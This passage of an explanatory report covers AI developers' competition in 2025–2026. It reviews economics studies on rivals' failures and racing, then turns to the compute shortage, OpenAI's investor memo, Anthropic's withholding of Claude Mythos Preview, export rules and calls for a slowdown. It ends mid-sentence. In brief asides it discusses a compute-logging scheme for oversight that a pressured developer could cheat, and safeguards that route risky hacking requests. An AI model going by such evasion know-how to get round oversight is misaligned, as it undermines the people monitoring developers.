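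Autor, Dorn and colleagues found in *Foreign Competition and Domestic Innovation* (2020) that Chinese imports reduced innovation in the United States. They compared listed manufacturers in industries with fast and slow growth in Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. To exclude changes that began in America, they used China's sales to eight other rich countries to predict each industry's imports.

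A firm's research spending fell by about 0.95 percent relative to other firms, and its worldwide sales by 0.8 percent, for each extra percentage point of exposure to Chinese imports. Patents also fell, roughly in proportion to sales and employment. The exposed firms shrank, but they don't seem to have cut research much more than anything else. Patents fell most at firms that had been less profitable or had less capital per worker.

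The main doubt about the American result is that the negative effect appears only after Autor and colleagues adjust for earlier trends. Computer makers were already patenting more before Chinese imports surged, while patenting in chemicals was flat. Imports then grew much faster in computers than in chemicals, so without the adjustment, patents and imports appear to rise together. The adjustment is reasonable, and Autor and colleagues found no similar fall in patents held by universities and governments, which don't compete with imports.

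The choice of method doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Autor and colleagues tried the quota approach that Bloom and colleagues had used in Europe, and got results similar to those from their own method. They suggest that the studies differ because more American firms were discouraged laggards. Earlier research had found wider technology gaps between leading and lagging firms in the United States than in Europe, so Aghion's theory would predict this difference. The larger losses at weaker American firms fit this explanation, but Autor and colleagues present it as speculation.

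The European result may also be wrong. Campbell and Mau (2019), in *Trade Induced Technological Change*, re-examined Bloom and colleagues' sample and found that patents per firm fell by 94 percent both among the firms most exposed to China and among unexposed firms. The unexposed firms started from a higher level, so they lost a larger number of patents. A method that gives any weight to numbers as well as percentages could therefore make the exposed firms look more innovative than they were. This serious objection makes the American finding the safer of the two.

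### When a rival's drug fails

A competitor's failure can help a firm by removing a rival, but it may also reveal that the firm's own approach won't work. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, separated these effects in drug development, where companies announce when they abandon a drug.

Krieger followed 10,639 projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. These trials are usually the first major test of whether a drug works. Krieger compared projects whose developers had just learned of a rival's failure with projects of the same age, for the same disease, whose developers hadn't.

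| Rival's abandoned drug | Change in a firm's rate of abandoning its own drug over the next two quarters |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same biological mechanism | 109% higher |
| Different disease, same mechanism | 17% higher |
| Same disease, different mechanism | No significant change |

Firms abandoned about 1.2 percent of projects in an average quarter, so a 109 percent increase brings the rate to about 2.5 percent. Firms continued the great majority of projects even after the most relevant bad news.

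On average, learning about the technology mattered more than losing a rival. But when few companies were working on a disease, firms were significantly more likely to continue after a rival drug with a different mechanism failed. When a drug with the same mechanism failed in another disease, the rate of abandonment rose by over 80 percent if few other firms were testing that mechanism, but by only 7 to 16 percent if many were. Firms with many such rivals may prefer to wait for more results before giving up. Companies whose drugs had already reached phase III didn't react to phase II failures.

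The main doubt is that two drugs with the same mechanism might fail for the same reason, without either company learning from the other. Krieger checked for this by focusing on projects that were less likely to have failed on their own, and the results held up. Abandonments also didn't rise in the three quarters before the rival's announcement, which they might have done if both drugs were already failing.

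The leading AI developers sell similar products based on similar technology, so they most resemble the first row of the table. By this analogy, an accident at one developer should make the others more cautious if they think it reveals a flaw in their own models. A developer that can blame the accident on its rival's carelessness would mainly see it as the loss of a competitor.

### A rule that made rivals' results visible

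Regulators can also change how much every firm knows about its rivals. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, studied a 2017 American rule that required drug companies to publish more of their trial results and publish them promptly. The share of completed phase II trials whose results were published within two years rose from 68 to 78 percent. Among unsuccessful trials, which companies had more reason to hide, it rose from 60 to 75 percent.

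Companies also slowed down. The median phase II trial took about 900 days to complete, up from about 700. After the rule, the share of phase I trials followed by another trial within a year fell from nearly 70 percent to less than half. Cancer trials that had been running for two years had fewer than four active sites on average, down from about eight.

Cunningham and colleagues think companies were waiting to learn from one another. Their reasoning can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a trial costs 40 and has a 50 percent chance of earning 100, so running it now is worth 10 on average. A rival is testing a similar drug, and the firm's own chance of success rises to 90 percent if the rival succeeds and drops to 10 percent if the rival fails. Waiting reduces the value of anything the firm does later by 40 percent. If the firm has a 40 percent chance of seeing the rival's result,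 waiting is worth 9.6, so it runs the trial now, but if that chance is 60 percent, waiting is worth 11.4, so it waits.

A firm can benefit from waiting even if it learns nothing about its own drug from the rival's trial. If the market has room for only one product, the firm can first check whether the rival has won and, if so, save the cost of a trial.

Because the rule took effect everywhere at once, a simple before-and-after comparison could also reflect rising costs or new ways of running trials. Cunningham and colleagues therefore looked at which companies had the most to gain by waiting. Companies were less likely to start a phase II trial when many related trials had finished but hadn't yet reported their results, but only from 2017 onwards. A general rise in costs can't easily explain that pattern, so the waiting explanation is fairly convincing, though the pattern doesn't show how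 much of the overall slowdown waiting caused.

This is some real-world support for Gan's result that publishing all findings would slow a race. But the companies also cut back on their own trials, which are needed to find out whether a drug is safe and effective, and Gan's model leaves out this drawback. If AI developers had to publish their safety tests, each might delay a release until it had seen the others' results, but each might also do less testing itself.

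### Racing to publish protein structures

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measures whether competition makes people careless, which none of the studies discussed so far does. The paper covers structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. They compete to publish first and usually can't see how far their rivals have got. The quality of their work can be measured because they deposit their results in a public database with objective quality scores.

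Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have looked to scientists before they started work on it. Proteins ranked near the top by this estimate were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those near the bottom. Scientists also finished work on them more than two months sooner, and the quality of that work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins may be harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job is to map many different proteins and who care less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less as importance rose, and they spent longer on important proteins. Difficulty may therefore explain part of the drop in quality, but probably not all of it.

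The researchers also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those told to imagine that a rival was probably working on the same project expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group's score for planned quality checks was only 3.4 percent lower. People may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, so the database is better evidence on quality than the survey.

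The rush is striking because the penalty for coming second is limited. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that losing teams are only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. Their papers receive 21 percent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). According to a summary by iSchools, a group of university information schools, 877 structural biologists greatly overestimated both how likely they were to be beaten and how much it would hurt them. Better information about rivals might therefore have reduced the rush, though neither study tested this.

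This research compares more and less competitive projects, not the same project before and after a shock. It is most relevant to a shock that makes winning more valuable to everyone. It also suggests that developers could cut corners even in a market that several of them can share.

### What carries over to AI developers

The evidence on how far firms are from the frontier is the easiest to misapply. A fifth of the British industries in the entry study were at least 50 percent behind their American equivalents. A developer a few months behind the leader is much closer than that, so the study gives little reason to expect such a developer to give up. If anything, the leading American developers resemble the firms near the frontier, which worked harder when competition increased.

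The type of shock also matters, because losing customers to cheap imports is a different problem from running short of an essential input. None of these studies covers such a shortage, so they can't show whether AI developers would protect research when chips are scarce. Most also measure changes over years, while AI developers may have to respond within weeks.

These studies also covered far more firms than there are leading AI developers. A typical manufacturer can treat its industry's progress as given, but each AI developer has to consider how its rivals will react to its choice. The closest match to AI is Krieger's finding for diseases with few competitors, where a rival's failure encouraged others to continue if it revealed nothing about the others' technology.

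The most important difference from AI is that no firm in these industries could destroy its rivals by accident. A poor protein structure can be a nuisance to other scientists, but a later team can improve it with a new experiment, which typically costs about \$120,000. A failed drug costs its developer money, and the company usually has its own reasons to stop developing it. A dangerous AI model may still look profitable to its developer, which would bear only part of the harm if the model caused a disaster. The drug companies' caution after a rival's failure is therefore weak evidence that AI developers would hold back after a rival's accident.

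## How developers responded to the compute shortage of 2026

None of those studies covers firms that run short of something they all need. AI developers ran short of compute in 2026, when demand for it grew faster than supply.

### Prices rise, then slip

Much of the new demand came from AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and use far more compute than chatbots. Companies measure this use in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*, an April 2026 Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, states that the service through which businesses use OpenAI's models processed 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 and 15 billion by late March. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that worldwide demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity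 to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. It calls these estimates highly uncertain.

Chip rental prices jumped. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reports a large rise in rents for Nvidia's B300. It also reports that Nvidia told investors in November that customers were renewing leases on its older Hopper chips, which include the H100, at up to twice the original rate. Nvidia sells these chips, so it had an incentive to emphasize strong demand.

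Within two weeks, however, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply. Three other articles show prices falling: NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese summary that gives some of The Information's figures; IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*, which quotes a December post by SemiAnalysis; and Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China*, which cites an index from the trading firm Liquid Compute.

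| Period | What customers rented | Change in price | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to April 2026 | Blackwell chip, per hour | \$2.75 to \$4.08 (up 48%) | Ornn, a data company |
| Year to October 2026 | H100, one-year contract | Up 60% | SemiAnalysis |
| Launch to November 2026 | B300 | Up more than 60% | Nvidia |
| 8 to 24 November 2026 | B200, on demand | Down 8.8% | Ornn |
| From late October 2026 | B300, per hour | \$7.72 to \$7.19 (down 7%) | Liquid Compute |
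| November 2026 | B300 and GB300 contracts | Down 10% | SemiAnalysis |

These figures cover different chips and contracts, so they don't form a single series, but they show that the market was still tight in mid-November and had eased somewhat by the end of the month. It eased partly because a new American export rule left some overseas data centres without the Chinese customers they had planned to serve.

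The relief may not have reached the largest developers. Elon Musk said that SpaceX was seeing lower prices for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but much higher prices for large blocks with fast connections. Training a leading model takes a large block. Musk is well informed but not neutral, since SpaceX rents out chips and was trying to rent more.

In the raffle contest, a rise in chip prices doesn't make firms buy fewer chips if the prize grows as fast. The shortage of 2026 fits that case. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend \$50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Prices rose much less than threefold, so OpenAI was buying far more chips. This is weak evidence about how firms would respond to a shortage caused by an earthquake or a blockade, which would reduce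 the supply of chips without making AI more valuable.

The competitors also partly caused the shock themselves. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes of the tight supply, because they were signing contracts for new capacity so quickly. Each of the two faced a shortage that resulted largely from its own success and the other's, whereas for a start-up it was an outside event.

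### Owners, tenants and small firms

Even a developer with its own data centres could run short of compute. Google had about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's total. Yet in June 2026 it limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it couldn't supply enough compute. Constantin (2026), in *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta*, relays this from the Financial Times, which also found that the limits affected several other customers. Google also agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX for about \$920 million a month.

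Higher chip rents also affected companies that owned their chips, because they gave up more income whenever they used a chip instead of renting it out. The analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that this opportunity cost was the real constraint on the big technology companies. About half of Google's AI compute goes to its cloud business, so its own AI lab competes with paying customers for chips.

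Companies that rent compute from a competitor are also probably served last when they ask for more, although a long contract protects what they already have. Microsoft is one of OpenAI's main suppliers and sells AI products that compete with OpenAI's. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that Microsoft allocates new chips first to its own Copilot products, then to its research, and then to customers of its cloud service, Azure. Hood said that Azure would have grown by more than 40 percent if it had received all the chips that came online over two quarters.

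Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, but a shortage at its rival Google still affected it because some of its internal work relied on Gemini. Meta told staff to use tokens more efficiently and moved work to its own model, Muse Spark.

The shortage hit small firms hardest. Cloud companies had once rented them chips without a long commitment, but by October 2026 suppliers wanted multiyear contracts, often with as much as 30 percent of the cost upfront and sometimes with a guarantor, according to the Journal's later report in Hindustan Times. In late 2025, CoreWeave had raised prices by more than 20 percent and started asking smaller customers for three-year contracts instead of one-year contracts.

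A start-up that needs \$10 million of compute a year must find \$9 million before it can start work if it has to sign for three years and pay 30 percent of the total in advance. A company with billions in revenue can sign the same contract easily, so these terms hurt laggards more than leaders, as a flat compliance bill does. Even a signed contract did not guarantee compute. The start-up Arcee lost a deal for both money and compute when its partner's data centre fell behind schedule.

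### What developers cut

Anthropic's customers noticed the shortage first. In the 90 days to 8 April, the service businesses use to access its models was available 98.95 percent of the time, which means it failed for nearly 23 hours. At the 99.99 percent that software companies typically promise, it would have failed for about 13 minutes. In late March, Anthropic began limiting usage between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. The head of Retool, a software company, preferred Anthropic's model but switched to OpenAI's because of the outages.

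OpenAI closed Sora, its app for generating videos, partly to free compute for coding and business products. According to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, the app was to go offline on 26 April and the version for programmers in September. OpenAI also began charging businesses for its coding tool by the token instead of by the message. GitHub and Windsurf, which also provide coding tools, introduced new limits in the same months.

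Gan's model of racing developers predicts that a developer that loses compute will cut what it uses to serve customers and protect its research. These responses fit that prediction only partly. OpenAI moved at least some of Sora's chips to serving other customers, who would pay more, and its finance chief spoke of "very tough trades" over projects the company was not pursuing because it lacked compute.

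The shortage did affect research at Google. Noam Shazeer, whom Google had paid \$2.7 billion to bring back in 2024, told a team that the company had cut its compute in favor of another project, then left for OpenAI. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that Demis Hassabis, who ran Google's AI lab until August, was frustrated by how little compute went to long-term research. A company can protect research as a whole and still leave its longest-term projects short of compute.

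The clearest match for Gan's prediction came in December, when Musk asked on social media for working GB300 chips to serve users of Grok, SpaceX's chatbot, so that the company could keep all its unrented capacity at its Colossus 2 data centre for training. But SpaceX was trying to keep both its customers and its training speed, which isn't possible in a model with a fixed stock of chips.

It is much harder to tell whether safety research lost compute. The Journal's accounts of these disputes don't cover it, and developers don't publish how much compute safety research receives. The nearest case is Meta, which had been using Gemini to remove harmful posts and scams when Google imposed its limit, but that is content moderation, not research into whether a powerful model is dangerous. It therefore remains unclear whether a shortage of chips also slows safety work, a point on which Gan's model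 and that of Jensen and colleagues differ.

### Renting from a rival

In late March, Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown visited Musk to ask for compute, although Musk had criticized Anthropic in public. In May, Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would lease more than 300 megawatts of compute from SpaceX. The deal covered all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100 equivalents and that the deal's price is up to \$15 billion a year, which may be well above the normal rate.

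In a raffle contest between only SpaceX and Anthropic, with the compute they had at the end of 2025, moving those 300,000 from SpaceX to Anthropic would cut SpaceX's chance of winning from 34 to 17 percent. The deal makes more sense if SpaceX couldn't use those chips as well as Anthropic could, or if it cared more about the rent than about winning. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Musk told engineers to put revenue per chip ahead of scores on AI tests. SpaceX was also planning to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100 equivalents.

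Meta, by contrast, decided not to supply Anthropic with any capacity for now. It debated the request after Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, called Meta's head of AI to ask. Meta has no cloud business and can use spare chips profitably in its advertising, so it had less to gain from renting them out. It may also have wanted to avoid helping a competitor, but the Journal doesn't give Meta's reasons.

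Unlike real developers, the firms in the contest models never trade compute with each other. Trade reduces the harm from a shock that hits developers unequally, because the developer that needs compute most urgently can buy more. But it also makes that developer dependent on a rival. Musk said that either side could end the SpaceX agreements, and NOWnews reports that customers can cancel on 90 days' notice after an initial period. A developer that gets much of its compute this way could lose it within months.

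The same flexibility helped Anthropic when prices fell. Sen cites a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200 chips, an older type. SpaceX cut its Blackwell price for smaller customers from about \$15 an hour to between \$10 and \$12. Anthropic's total commitment to SpaceX still came to as much as \$120.5 billion through 2029.

There is some evidence of hoarding. The Journal found that companies were signing for more capacity than they needed as a hedge. In December, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported, citing brokers, that some start-ups seemed to have overcommitted. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59 percent of attendees wanted to sell and 23 percent wanted to buy.

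Fear of running out would explain this, but so would bad forecasts. The head of the AI assistant company Instinct said that buying enough compute for 100 million users could sink the company if those users never came, while an investor in AI start-ups pointed out that buying too little would stunt its growth. Some start-ups expected demand that never appeared and had to resell the compute they had leased.

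Buying chips to keep them from a rival would be a different kind of hoarding, and none of these reports shows a leading developer doing it. Motive is hard to establish because, when supply is fixed, every purchase leaves fewer chips for other buyers. Thompson describes Anthropic's purchase of Google-designed chips as taking supply from Google, but the purchase would have had that effect whatever Anthropic's motive.

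### OpenAI's memo to its investors

In a memo to investors on 8 April 2026, with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame," OpenAI described how it thought the compute shortage had affected it and Anthropic. Companies rarely put such comparisons in writing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reported the memo the next day. Kim, who saw the memo, gives its figures in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. The figures measure compute by the electricity it can draw.

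| | 2025 | End of 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.9 GW | Not stated | "Low double digits" |
| Anthropic, as OpenAI estimated it | 1.4 GW | 3–4 GW | 7–8 GW |

OpenAI told its investors that it was "materially ahead" and that the gap was widening. The table shows a gap of 0.5 gigawatts in 2025, which would grow to at least 2 in 2027 if OpenAI reached 10. But a developer's chances in the raffle contest depend on the ratio of capacities, which might not increase. With 1.9 gigawatts against 1.4 in 2025, OpenAI would win 58 percent of the time. In 2027, it would win 56 percent of the time with 10 against 8, or 63 percent with 12 against 7.

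In the memo, OpenAI also argued that the gap mattered because compute had come to limit what a company could sell, and that Anthropic had spent too cautiously because it underestimated how fast demand would grow. So OpenAI had compared its estimate of Anthropic's exposure to the shortage with its own exposure, and concluded that the shortage was an opportunity.

OpenAI wrote this memo to persuade potential investors. Critics had called its spending on data centres excessive, and both it and Anthropic were considering selling shares to the public. Anthropic had just announced a powerful new model and annualized revenue of more than \$30 billion. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's share of American companies' spending on AI had fallen from 50 to 27 percent, while Anthropic's had risen to 40. OpenAI therefore had reason to emphasize compute, where it was still ahead. The memo is good evidence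 that OpenAI tracked Anthropic's compute closely, but weaker evidence of what OpenAI's managers privately believed.

The estimate of 1.4 gigawatts is plausible, though outsiders can't check it properly. Anthropic reportedly spent just over 40 percent as much on cloud computing as OpenAI did in 2025, which suggests a lower figure, unless most of Anthropic's growth came late in the year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic had more than a million H100 equivalents, but it relied partly on the memo, so the two estimates are not independent.

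OpenAI's memo had forecast 3 to 4 gigawatts for Anthropic in 2026, which soon looked too low. In April, Anthropic signed large new agreements with Amazon and Google and added CoreWeave as a supplier, and the SpaceX deal followed in May. By then, some outside forecasters expected Anthropic and OpenAI each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year. A developer can estimate a rival's loss correctly and still misjudge how the rival will respond. Thompson had expected Anthropic to solve its shortage by buying compute at high prices, reasoning that a company with enough eager customers can find the money for chips.

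Anthropic's compute purchases were not a response to the memo, since Brown had already visited Musk in March. They are also weak evidence against the discouragement effect, which would lead a firm that is far behind to reduce its effort. Anthropic was behind in compute but ahead in sales to businesses, and a contest model with one prize and one kind of effort can't be used to determine which of the two companies was behind overall.

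### Why Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview

In early April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it only to selected organizations. Anthropic wrote in its report on the model that it had decided against a general release because the model's capabilities had increased so much. The main worry was hacking. The company said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It wanted defenders to fix them first. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic's plan to release models of this class widely once it had built safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. He found the risk credible enough to justify the wait.

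Thompson saw other possible reasons for keeping Mythos from the public. Anthropic couldn't properly serve the models it already sold, and offering a more demanding one to subscribers who pay a flat fee would have made the outages worse. Withholding it would also make it harder for other companies to train cheaper models on its answers, which would help Anthropic keep its prices high. Thompson didn't dismiss the security risk and supported using Mythos to find flaws before attackers could. Quartz reports that OpenAI's memo referred investors to an earlier analysis by Thompson that raised the shortage explanation. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that explanation, because it made Mythos look like evidence of Anthropic's weakness.

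Later events do not show whether Anthropic had been waiting for safeguards or for chips, because both constraints eased at about the same time. Anthropic leased the SpaceX capacity in May, and on 9 June it released Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for general use, at twice the price of its Opus models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes safeguards that pass risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model.

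Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 on the same day, with some of those safeguards removed, but only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model, so a chip shortage can't explain why the public got only Fable 5. By June, at least, Anthropic was restricting access because of danger. That makes its stated reason for restricting access in April more believable, but it doesn't show that the shortage played no part.

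Both reasons were probably real. A company that couldn't have served a new model to everyone gives up little by withholding it. The shortage therefore made caution easier for Anthropic, but it also made the limited release weaker evidence of how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety. Rivals couldn't learn from the April 2026 release whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model when it had chips to spare.

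### How much rivals could see

Developers learned about each other's compute from announcements, company accounts and pictures of building sites. A supplier's accounts can reveal a customer's plans. For example, Nvidia disclosed in November that it had guaranteed up to \$105 billion for a single campus in Ohio where OpenAI plans to lease space. Satellite images can show a data centre's buildings and cooling equipment, but not whose programs are running inside.

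Announced deals tend to overstate how much compute a rival has. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reports that OpenAI had signed contracts for 10 gigawatts by the end of April. Four months earlier, it had 1.9 gigawatts running. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, told the Journal that suppliers had cancelled many announced projects and built others much smaller than promised. Even chips that suppliers have sold may sit idle for months. Epoch AI counts about 20 million H100 equivalents sold worldwide by the end of 2025 but thinks that only 12 to 16 million were running.

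The shortage also made chip ownership a less reliable guide to which developer was using the chips. After May 2026, a rival that assumed SpaceX used all its own chips would have credited about 300,000 H100 equivalents to the wrong developer. The deal was public, so a careful rival could correct the error, but a private lease of the same size might have gone unnoticed for some time.

Anthropic's service outages and limits were the quickest signs of trouble, because anyone could see them on the day they happened. But they showed only that customers were getting less than they wanted. A developer that gives customers too little compute to protect research looks the same from outside as one that is short of compute everywhere, but it is a much more dangerous competitor.

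Internal models were even harder to observe. Rivals learned how capable Mythos was because Anthropic chose to publish its results. When the Journal reported that OpenAI was moving compute to products based on a new model, it could give the model's code name, Spud, but could not say how capable it was. Data on chips would not have shown that either.

Developers disclosed almost nothing about how they divided compute between customers, capability research and safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers log every job their chips run and publish the totals. In its hypothetical example, capability research takes 66 percent of a developer's compute in a race and 20 percent when the developer is pacing itself. Dean and Larsen warn that a developer under pressure could cheat the basic version of the scheme, but argue that extra checks could keep the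 error to about 6 percent.

Published totals that could be wrong by six percentage points would be accurate enough to show whether a developer had switched from racing to pacing, but they might miss smaller responses. In Gan's model, when one developer cuts its research to 10 percent, its rivals cut theirs by only four points, so nobody could be sure from the totals that the rivals had slowed down at all.

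## How developers responded to new rules and calls to slow down, 2025–2026

The compute shortage resulted largely from the developers' own success. In 2025 and 2026, governments also changed the rules for many developers at once, and some of the industry's leaders and staff called on everyone to slow down.

### Europe's code of practice

In July 2025, just before the EU's AI Act began to impose duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for them. Companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it. Others must still comply, but have to show it by other means.

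The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers only the most powerful models. Companies that sign it promise to assess severe risks and report serious incidents, but they don't accept any limit on how fast they develop AI.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed all three chapters of the code, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow down AI in Europe. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

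These signatures are weak evidence about who cared most about safety. The law applied to every company whether it signed or not, including Meta, which refused. xAI accepted the safety chapter but rejected the other two, which suggests that safety duties weren't what it most wanted to avoid. Rivals could see at once who had signed, but not how much safety work anyone did as a result.

### Closing the door on rented chips

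A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 hit the companies it targeted, mainly Chinese ones, much harder. American export controls already barred the sale of Nvidia's best chips to China, so Chinese developers rented them abroad. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) describes how Alibaba and ByteDance trained models in Southeast Asia in data centres owned by non-Chinese companies, which was legal at the time.

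Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the requirement can also apply to chips already installed, if a data centre starts using them for such a customer. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The Colossus 1 data centre, which Anthropic rents from SpaceX, has roughly 400 times that much computing power.

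Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China," according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. He reasoned that every Chinese developer would have less advanced compute, however early it had started leasing. Companies seldom say publicly how they think a shock has affected their rivals, but Lau was explaining likely delays to investors, who would worry less if they thought Tencent's competitors had the same problem.

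Developers' exposure varied widely. CNA cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that overseas rentals could supply about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. A developer that trains entirely abroad could lose nearly all its compute, while one that trains at home might lose none directly.

The details below come mainly from The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* and Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. All three articles rely heavily on unnamed sources.

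| Developer | Exposure to the rule | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Rents its training compute, preferably overseas | Seeking capacity in Europe; plans to approach Chinese chipmakers |
| Z.AI (Zhipu) | Next flagship could slip to early 2027 or later | Released a smaller model with a new design |
| Tencent | Planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027 | May move up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers |
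| Alibaba | Planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia chips overseas | Spending more on its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Banks are reconsidering loans to one of its suppliers | Spending more on its own chips |
| DeepSeek | Trains in China | Training its next flagship on Huawei chips |

Moonshot has the most to lose. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person who knows its operations told the Business Times that the gap between major models could grow from six months to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas compute. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then arrive in mid-2027.

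Moonshot also gave up a \$150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). It had agreed to pay about half the price upfront, rather than the more typical 15 percent, so it must have been short of compute before the rule.

These delays have other causes besides the rule. Z.AI had planned to release its flagship in November but was already late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, who expects those defences to slow updates to existing models first, while the loss of compute mainly hurts the large training runs behind new flagships. A rival that sees only a late release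 can't tell which of the two caused the delay.

None of the workarounds looks easy. Renting in Europe doesn't avoid the rule, because it applies worldwide. Some Chinese companies are considering going through local firms with no obvious link to China, but the rule covers indirect access too. Chinese chips are a more lasting solution, though factories can't make enough of them. DeepSeek may therefore suffer indirectly, since Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance will compete with it for the limited supply.

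VOA reports that some data centres already serving Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue, and that American officials will judge each request separately. The size of the shock will depend on how many requests they approve, so Moonshot's estimate for a total loss of access is closer to a worst case than a forecast.

American developers stand to gain when a Chinese rival's costs rise, but they may not reduce their effort. Suppose two American firms and one Chinese firm compete for a prize of 100 in the raffle contest. A unit of effort costs each American firm 1 and the Chinese firm 1.5. Each American firm then exerts 24.5 units and the Chinese firm 8.2. If the Chinese firm's cost rises to 2, it gives up, and each American firm's profit rises from 18.4 to 25. Each American firm's effort rises only slightly, to 25 units, because it still has an equally strong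 American rival. If only one American firm were competing, the same cost increase would lead it to cut its effort from 24 units to 22.2.

The example overstates the effect on Chinese developers, who are buying other chips rather than giving up. But it shows why a setback for a developer that is far behind may do little to slow a close race between the leaders.

### Willing to slow down if everyone else does

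At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other competitor paused too, and he said, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Fudenberg and Koh, who quote the exchange, infer that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did too. That condition is hard to meet because the rivals include Chinese developers.

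In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 of them. They warned that every company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but didn't call for an immediate one.

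Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab signed the statement, according to Metz and Ghaffary in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Anthropic endorsed it as a company. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely.

One signatory, John Schulman of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. In game theory, something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, common knowledge is useful when danger is moderate, because each firm's best choice then depends on what it expects the other to do. But signing required little of the signatories, and most of them don't decide how fast their companies develop AI, so the statement gave rivals only a weak reason to expect restraint.

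OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, didn't sign. In an interview released the same day, he said that developers might have to slow down, but in a way that didn't feel like "regulatory capture" (companies bending rules to serve their own interests) or "collusion," according to ARY News' *'AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare'* (2026).

### OpenAI pauses alone

Three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had slowed some of its training without waiting for its rivals. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good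 at hacking.

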